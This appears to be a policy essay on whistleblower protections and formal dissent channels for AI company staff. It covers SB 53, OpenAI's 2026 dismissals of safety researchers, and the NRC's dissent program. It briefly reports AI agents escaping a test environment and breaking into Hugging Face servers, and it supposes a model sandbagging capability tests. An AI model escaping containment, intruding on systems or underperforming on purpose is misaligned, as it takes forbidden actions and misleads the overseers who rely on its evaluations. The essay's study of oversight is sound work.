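The most specific American law in force is California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. It bars frontier developers from silencing or punishing certain employees who disclose a violation of the act or a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The act covers disclosures to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager above the employee, or a colleague with power to investigate or fix the problem, but it does not list journalists or outside researchers.

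The protection for reports of danger applies only to "covered employees". *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, from the Institute for Law & AI, a research group, explains that their jobs include assessing, managing or addressing safety risks. Other employees are protected when they report a violation of the act, but not when they report a danger that breaks no law. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, attributes the narrow eligibility to late amendments. An engineer who makes models faster could easily be the first to notice that one is dangerous, but might not qualify as a covered employee.

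SB 53 also requires large developers to run an internal channel where covered employees can report anonymously. The company must send the employee a monthly update on its investigation and any action it has taken (statutory text on FindLaw). At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except anyone accused in a report. This is the closest American law comes to giving AI staff a right to a response. But a company can comply by reporting progress, without giving a reasoned answer to a technical argument. AIWI found that OpenAI's policy did not mention the monthly or quarterly duties, though the company may carry them out anyway.

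The act sets a high bar for catastrophic risk, which Sayidali and colleagues describe as more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. This leaves open much of the gap in whistleblower protection that Bullock and Arnold (2025) describe in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, an Institute for Law & AI article written before SB 53 passed. They imagine a company whose safety tests show that users could trick its new model into carrying out devastating cyberattacks. Under pressure from competitors, the company releases the model with safeguards that staff consider easy to evade, and publicly misrepresents the test results. It is far from certain that any of this is illegal, so an employee who told the government might have no remedy if the company fired them.

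SB 53 would help in some versions of this case. For example, if the company's public statements violated the act, any employee covered by California law could report them. But the attacks that Bullock and Arnold imagine would cause tens of millions of dollars in damage. Unless more than 50 people were also hurt, that danger alone would fall well short of California's threshold.

The proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced with bipartisan support in May 2025, would go further. It would protect employees who tell the government, or people inside the company, about a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if no one has broken a law. Companies could not use contracts to take these rights away or force disputes into private arbitration. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed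 an amendment to the annual defense bill that would provide almost the same protections and extend them to contractors. Both proposals were still pending in August, when Sayidali and colleagues urged Congress to strengthen them.

AI companies worry that broad protection could expose trade secrets. Bullock and Arnold accept that a badly drafted law could let a disgruntled employee hand valuable technical secrets to a competitor. In a summary of its own policy, OpenAI (2026) cites national security as a reason to keep its ban on revealing trade secrets, except in legally protected disclosures. The federal bill addresses much of this worry by limiting who can receive the information, since an official can investigate a dangerous model without publishing how it works. However, the bill would not protect a warning to the press or a watchdog group, and Bullock and Arnold think it would probably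 not cover highly speculative future harms.

State protections may not last. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports on a House draft that would override state AI laws for three years. If such a law overrode SB 53's whistleblower rules without replacing them, AI company staff in California would lose those protections.

European law gives staff more freedom to go public. A 2019 EU directive protects people who report breaches of EU law, and Transformer notes that the EU's AI Act includes specific protections for whistleblowers who work with AI companies. The EU has launched a secure online tool for reporting concerns about these companies. According to the European appendix of OpenAI's policy, the directive's protections extend to former employees, contractors and job applicants. They can cover a disclosure to the media, for instance if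 the authorities failed to act in time or the person reasonably believes there is an imminent danger to the public. These protections depend on a possible breach of EU law, so an employee who reports a lawful decision they consider reckless may not be protected.

None of these laws would settle a disagreement. Bullock and Arnold consider it a strength that the federal bill "imposes no affirmative obligations" on companies beyond not retaliating against whistleblowers. That makes the bill easy to comply with and easier to pass, but a company could comply fully without ever considering whether the employee was right.

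### The October 2026 dismissals

OpenAI's dismissal of three safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, shows how these routes work in practice. The Wall Street Journal reported the dismissals on October 1, 2026. Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of a July incident in which the company's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit evaluator that OpenAI had brought in to examine the incident. Wang was a program manager on the safety team.

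OpenAI said that the three safety researchers it fired had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. According to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), the company said it had found a pattern of misconduct involving several violations, but it did not disclose the details or link the dismissals to METR or Hugging Face. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) quotes a public statement from October 9 in which OpenAI said the decision was "not about safety concerns or speaking out".

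The researchers give a different account. Korbak said OpenAI told him, orally and not in writing, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job", he wrote. Wang said OpenAI told her she was fired for accessing an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting, and that she asked to have it removed when she no longer needed it, but the IT department never completed the request. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models open to monitoring. The three say he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes OpenAI fired all three of them for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests.

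In a four-page letter on October 8, they denied leaking concerns about the monitoring of OpenAI's Astra model to The Information, a technology news site, and said the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. They also feared that OpenAI would use the affair to end its work with METR or give outside auditors less access.

Whether Korbak needed whistleblower protection depends on what OpenAI had authorized him to tell METR. If he stayed within his instructions, he was doing his job and should not have needed it. If he went beyond them, it is hard to find a rule that protected him. METR is a private organization, and OpenAI's policy protects outside reports only if they go to public authorities. The policy also lists unauthorized disclosure to third parties as misconduct. SB 53 and the federal bill have similar limits. The same problem applies to material that Balesni shared with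 other companies. Wang's case does not depend on a disclosure, so these rules would help her only if she could show that the email access was a pretext.

The letter raised disagreements about safety policy, such as how much access outside auditors should have. A current employee could take these to the Compliance team. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), which cites TechCrunch, the researchers addressed the letter to three bodies, including the Safety Advisory Group and the board's Safety and Security Committee. Compliance can escalate a concern to either one. But the three researchers were former employees by then, and OpenAI's policy appears to cover former employees only in Europe. The policy also gave them no right to a reply.

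If OpenAI dismissed them for raising concerns, it broke its own ban on retaliation, but that would be difficult to prove. The same difficulty arose in earlier disputes at the company. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former researcher, says OpenAI fired him for leaking after he had sent the board a memo on weak security. According to thezvi's *OpenAI #8*, he also says the company told him it would not have fired him without the memo. Sayidali and colleagues report that OpenAI fired a safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies.

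In each case the company gave a reason unrelated to the person's safety concerns, and outsiders cannot tell whether it was the real reason. The NRC's Inspector General could not settle that question in its 2010 audit either, but its auditors could examine the records and did not report to the managers they were checking. For the October dismissals, the public has only OpenAI's description of its own investigation and the accounts of the people it fired.

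## Whether the NRC model would work for AI

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, recommends the DPO program as a model for dissent within a single US government project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that matches or exceeds people at every kind of mental work. She takes no position on whether such a project is likely or wise, and she did not design the dissent channel for private companies such as OpenAI or Anthropic.

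Under her plan, members of technical teams could take safety concerns to a dissent resolution channel. A panel would review each case, and she suggests drawing its members from the project's internal audit team. A surrogate could represent dissenters who want to stay anonymous. Both contractors and government employees could use the channel, and dissenters could appeal the result.

She also wants stronger legal protection. Congress could amend whistleblower law to cover dissent channels explicitly, for both employees and contractors. It could also relax the requirement that a contractor's disclosure concern a "substantial and specific danger", which is hard to prove when experts disagree about the risks of AI. Contractors would then need only a reasonable belief that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely.

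Parts of this go beyond the NRC's rules. Hastings-Woodhouse describes appealing the panel's "final decision", but an NRC panel only advises the manager who decides, and NRC contractors cannot appeal. She does not present these as changes, so she may have thought the NRC program was stronger than it is. Her channel would also be part of a project with a board of technical experts that Congress would empower to block the training of new models. A private company could copy the channel without giving anyone that power.

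The case for copying the NRC at a private company therefore needs its own argument, which depends on four claims:

1. Technical staff sometimes see dangers that leaders miss.
2. Existing routes do not settle technical disagreements when nobody has broken a rule.
3. The NRC process settles such disagreements fairly.
4. A company could reproduce what makes the process work.

### Do staff see dangers that leaders miss?

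Hastings-Woodhouse expects technical teams to notice dangerous capabilities first, because they work directly with the models. She points to aviation, where accidents often result from a failure to pass warnings upward, so training now teaches junior crew members to challenge their seniors.

In a more recent example, several thrusters failed in 2024 on Boeing's Starliner capsule as it carried two astronauts to the International Space Station, where they stayed for months. According to Astronomy's *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap* (2026), witnesses told investigators that the debate over how to bring the astronauts home involved yelling in meetings, safety engineers "being berated", and a climate in which people ignored dissenting views. The investigators also found that NASA's wish to keep two companies flying astronauts had influenced its view of the risks.

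But leaders may know about a danger and be more willing than their staff to accept it. William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, gives an example in *Principles for the AGI Race*. While OpenAI was drafting its Preparedness Framework, staff discussed whether the company should ever release a model in the framework's "Critical" category, which covered dangers to all of humanity. A senior executive asked whether Saunders couldn't imagine a situation where he would want to release one. An engineer has no special authority on whether to accept such a danger, and a panel of engineers would have little more.

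Even so, Saunders and several colleagues objected, and OpenAI committed not to release such models unless it could first reduce the risk. The first claim also requires staff to be right only occasionally, since a review is meant to separate good objections from bad ones. At the NRC, at least two of 47 filings changed a decision. The claim holds up well for factual disputes, such as whether a test was good enough, and less well for disputes about how much risk to accept.

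### Do existing routes leave disagreements unsettled?

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic promises a reasoned decision on the technical question in dispute. OpenAI's safety review mainly checks that the right people had enough information, and nobody at Anthropic has to answer a comment on a Risk Report.

A skeptic could reply that good companies settle these questions in ordinary conversation. POGO agrees that formal channels are needed less when leaders welcome dissent, but notes that leaders change and employees cannot count on new leaders being as open.

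NASA's experience suggests that managers need a formal decision too. *Technical Authority and Formal Dissent* (Hyde, Trenkle and Leitner, 2023), a presentation for NASA engineers, describes a problem called "churn". In its most common form, a project accepts a technical risk, some engineers still strongly disagree, and the argument drags on because nobody files the formal dissent that would force a resolution. An AI company could easily have the same problem with a disputed safety test. The claim that managers need a formal decision is the best supported of the four.

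### Does the NRC settle disputes fairly?

The evidence here is much weaker. The manager who decides a DPO usually runs the office that took the disputed position, and only a minority of the filers interviewed in 2000 thought the agency had directly addressed their issues. POGO reports a better result from 2013, when 89% of filers who answered a survey said the panel had reviewed their issues in good time, though that may have been only eight people out of nine.

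Other agencies have partly fixed the problem of managers judging their own offices. The Department of Energy's *Differing Professional Opinions for Technical Issues* (2011) sets out a process based partly on the NRC's, according to POGO. Where practicable, the person who decides must be senior to, or independent of, the manager who made the contested decision. That person can reject the panel's recommendation only if an Under Secretary, one of the department's most senior officials, agrees. A company would do better to copy this version than the NRC's.

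The NRC model would also be harder to apply to AI because AI safety standards are much less precise. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that a reactor's designers must show the NRC that they expect a large core meltdown less than once in 10,000 years. An engineer can dispute that calculation, and a panel can check it. AI companies have no comparable figure for a model escaping human control, and Saunders doubts that AI risk calculations will ever be as good as those in nuclear physics.

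Even without settling how dangerous a model is, a panel could usefully decide whether the company's tests support the company's conclusion, and ask for better tests if they don't. The company would then need a rule for cases where the evidence remains unclear, and dissenters will rarely win if that rule always favors release.

### Could a company reproduce it?

Many proposals for governing AI borrow from nuclear policy. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that do so and found that critics often consider the two fields too different, because AI has uses throughout the economy and changes quickly, and private organizations do much of the development. Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even when a policy doesn't transfer, because the reasons it fails are informative. For the DPO program, the most important difference is that the NRC is a regulator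 and AI labs are companies.

#### Reactor operators

AI developers are more like the companies that run nuclear reactors than like the NRC. Like those companies, they build or operate a dangerous technology and lose money when they stop. The rules that protect reactor workers are therefore a closer precedent than the DPO program, which is for the regulator's own staff and contractors.

The NRC's *Sanctions for Discrimination Against Employees Who Raise Safety Concerns* describes these rules. If a reactor operator or its contractor punishes a worker for raising a safety concern, the NRC can take enforcement action against the company and sometimes against the manager responsible. The worker can also complain to the Department of Labor, which provides personal remedies that the NRC cannot. The NRC wants workers to feel free to speak to their managers or to the agency "regardless of the merits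 of the concern".

The agency has been more cautious about telling operators how to handle dissent. In a 1996 policy statement, it said it expects operators to maintain a "safety conscious work environment", in which workers can raise concerns without fear. In 2003 the commissioners rejected a staff recommendation to pursue a formal rule on overseeing these work environments and asked for guidance on best practices instead. None of these measures requires an operator to give a dissenting engineer an independent panel and a reasoned decision.

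The nuclear industry's example supports protection from reprisal, backed by an expert regulator, more clearly than it supports a DPO program inside each company. California's SB 53 protects some AI staff from reprisal, but it does not create a regulator that licenses and inspects their employers.

#### Profit and independence

The Energy Department's program shows how a dissent process can cover employees of private companies. Contractors run the department's national laboratories, and POGO counted more than 95,000 contractor personnel and 14,000 government employees. Staff of contractors and subcontractors can file a DPO about environmental, safety or health issues, and can appeal to an Under Secretary. The chair of the panel reviewing the DPO must be a department employee. An Under Secretary can also stop work at a site until the department resolves the issue. The process has not ended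 retaliation at the laboratories, where POGO describes a well-documented history of it, but a contractor's engineer can at least get a decision from someone the contractor doesn't employ.

An AI company has no government department above it to play this role. It would also struggle to follow the Energy Department's rule that nobody with a direct personal or financial interest in the outcome can sit on a panel. AI company staff often own shares in their employer, so a strict version of the rule would exclude many of the people who understand the models best. Saunders argues that, even apart from money, people who have spent a lot of time building something and making it safe cannot be trusted to think critically about its risks.

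NASA dealt with a similar conflict after the loss of the space shuttle Columbia. The accident investigators recommended an engineering authority with no responsibility for schedule or cost. According to Hyde and colleagues, NASA now has separate chains of authority for engineering, safety and health, and the first two have funding and reporting lines independent of projects. These authorities guide a dissenter through the Formal Dissent process. The two sides agree on the details of the dispute, and each sets out its view of the risks. If the decision doesn't satisfy the dissenter, the case can go up the chain as far as the head of NASA.

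A company could copy this by giving its safety staff a separate budget and a reporting line to the board. This would help, but only to a point. On Starliner, NASA had both the independent authorities and the dissent process, and people still ignored dissenting views in meetings.

Pfizer was the only private business among the four organizations that Harrison compared with the NRC. It had an ombudsman, several routes for raising concerns and a strong emphasis on confidentiality, but its system focused on compliance, and Harrison thought the NRC's process had to be broader. He recommended that the NRC use an ombudsman, or someone with similar skills, to coach the people in a dispute and deal informally with its non-technical side. An AI company could appoint an ombudsman quickly and cheaply. The ombudsman might help a nervous employee come forward, but someone else would still have to decide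 whether the employee was right.

#### Secrecy and outside checks

AI companies guard their technical methods closely, but they can still let engineers dispute a safety decision before an internal panel. Nuclear weapons engineers can already do this, because the Energy Department's process covers the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after American nuclear weapons.

Secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to judge whether the reviews are fair. The public knows about the NRC's reprisal study because the agency released it under the Freedom of Information Act, which does not apply to private companies. An AI company could publish the number of cases and their outcomes, and let an outside auditor read the files. But it could stop when the results became embarrassing, unless a law or contract required it to continue.

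The NRC's independent Inspector General is an advantage, though a limited one. Inspectors general can only recommend changes, and they do not always side with dissenters. POGO describes how Lawrence Criscione, an NRC engineer, sent congressional offices an unclassified report about the danger a dam failure posed to a reactor. After his superiors complained, the Inspector General referred him to the Justice Department for alleged computer fraud, but the prosecutor declined to bring a case. An investigator hired and paid by an AI company would probably be even less independent.

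#### A channel for show

A company could set up a dissent channel mainly to look responsible. Government agencies have created channels that hardly anyone uses or trusts. A former diplomat likened the State Department's Dissent Channel to "a shredder". The US Agency for International Development opened its own channel in 2011, and the official who helped create it could remember it being used only once before he left in 2013.

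Critics might also fear that a channel would keep warnings inside the company. When the State Department created its channel, a senior official said of dissent, "we want to keep it in the house". Thomas Boyatt, a diplomat who had criticized American policy on Cyprus before the Turkish invasion of 1974, chose not to give his dissent memo to Congress or the press. He later wrote that the decision had haunted him.

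Both dangers are serious, but a company could reduce them. It could publish its deadlines and results, and state in writing that employees who use the channel keep any right they have to take their concerns outside the company, as they do at the NRC. If an AI company required employees to stay silent in exchange for a hearing, they would be worse off than they are now.

A company could reproduce the NRC's procedure, including the panel and the written reasons, but it could not reproduce the outside checks by itself. Those checks matter more at a company than at the NRC because a company's decision-makers have more to lose from agreeing with the dissenter.

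### A hypothetical release

The remaining obstacle is speed. Suppose an AI company requires extra safeguards for any model that could guide an amateur through making a biological weapon. Its testing team concludes in a draft report that a new model falls below this threshold. One evaluator disagrees because she thinks that the team gave the model too few attempts at the hardest tasks, and that the model may have deliberately underperformed, which researchers call sandbagging.

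The draft circulates for 10 business days before a manager signs it. The company plans to release the model 20 business days after the signature and its successor three months later. The schedule is invented too, but leading developers now release models every few months.

If the company followed the NRC's steps, the evaluator could file a DPO once the manager had signed the report. She would explain why the tests were inadequate, describe the danger if she was right, and suggest people for the panel. She and the panel would agree on the question to investigate, perhaps "do these tests support the finding?" The panel would then read the test records, interview the team and report its conclusions. The head of the department that produced the finding would decide. With non-concurrence, she could object to the draft ten days before the manager signed.

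Times in the table are in business days from the signature, with the release on day 20. The DPO figures are the NRC's 2023 and 2026 targets. The non-concurrence figures are the 59 days that cases have historically taken and the 2026 target, both from Nuclear News.

| Route | Filed | Decided | Compared with the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, 2023 timetable | Day 0 | Day 135 | 115 days after |
| DPO with appeal, 2023 timetable | Day 0 | Day 227 | 207 days after |
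| DPO, 2026 target | Day 0 | Days 11 to 21 | From 9 days before to 1 day after |
| Non-concurrence, historical time | 10 days before signature | Day 49 | 29 days after |
| Non-concurrence, 2026 target | 10 days before signature | Days 1 to 5 | 15 to 19 days before |

Under the 2023 timetable, the successor would be released before the panel finished its report. A late decision could still be useful, because the company could add safeguards to a model on its own servers or withdraw it. But it could not recall copies of a model it had published for anyone to download.

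The 2026 target is much closer to the pace of AI releases, but it leaves little time to design and run new tests. Ranking issues by safety significance, as the NRC now does, could also put the evaluator at a disadvantage if whoever ranks her case relies on the report she disputes.

Non-concurrence suits a release better than a differing professional opinion does, partly because of timing and partly because of who has to make the case. Before managers sign off on a release, they still have to defend it. Once the company has announced a launch date and customers are waiting, an objector has to persuade them to reverse a public commitment.

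The NRC's version would need changes, though. The manager who is due to sign the disputed document also judges the objection and, as Harrison notes, can sign before the evaluation is complete if there is a "compelling reason". An AI company in a close race would probably find such a reason before every launch. NASA has a better rule. POGO reports that NASA usually holds off on a disputed decision, and that managers who go ahead anyway must acknowledge the risk and accept responsibility for it. An AI company could combine this rule with a quick review by someone outside the product team. It would still need something like a DPO for dangers that staff discover after the launch.

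Neither process is fast enough for an emergency, so Hastings-Woodhouse proposes letting any technical staff member who suspects an extreme and imminent risk halt a training run immediately. The person might have to justify the halt within an hour, and longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people. She compares this to the cable that any worker on a Toyota production line can pull to stop it. She accepts that someone could abuse the power to sabotage the project, and offers a weaker version in which staff can only request a pause.

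### AI regulators and testing institutes

The DPO program would need far fewer changes to fit an AI regulator or a government testing institute than to fit an AI lab. Dissenting staff at a regulator or institute, like those at the NRC, would often be disputing their agency's judgment about another organization's technology. The agency would not lose sales by admitting a mistake. A U.S. federal body would also be subject to public-records law and congressional oversight, as the NRC is; two members of Congress have demanded its records of staff dissent.

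In the hypothetical case above, the evaluator might work for a government institute that had tested the model and agreed with the company. She would use her DPO to ask the institute to correct its own finding, and the company's executives would have no say in the result.

How much this achieved would depend on the agency's powers. The NRC can act on a successful DPO by changing what it requires of a reactor operator. An institute that only tests and advises could correct its report, but the company might release the model anyway. Saunders describes a body of this kind, the Frontier Model Division proposed in California's 2024 bill SB 1047. It would have advised the state attorney general and had no power to impose fines. Saunders hoped it would recruit people who understood AI to represent the public, but Anthropic successfully argued for its removal from the bill.

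A small institute might also struggle to find three qualified people who had not worked on the disputed test. It could follow the Energy Department's rules, which allow a panel of one and let outside experts take part.

Political pressure is harder to deal with. A government agency doesn't sell AI models, but it may serve a government that wants its country's companies to win. The NRC's recent changes to the DPO program followed demands from Congress and the White House for faster regulation. Staff may also bring political disputes into a technical channel. In Stand Up for Science's *The NASA Voyager Declaration*, NASA employees invoked the Formal Dissent policy against agency-wide changes. An AI regulator would need to decide early whether its staff could dispute the government's choice of danger threshold, or only a finding that a model is below it.
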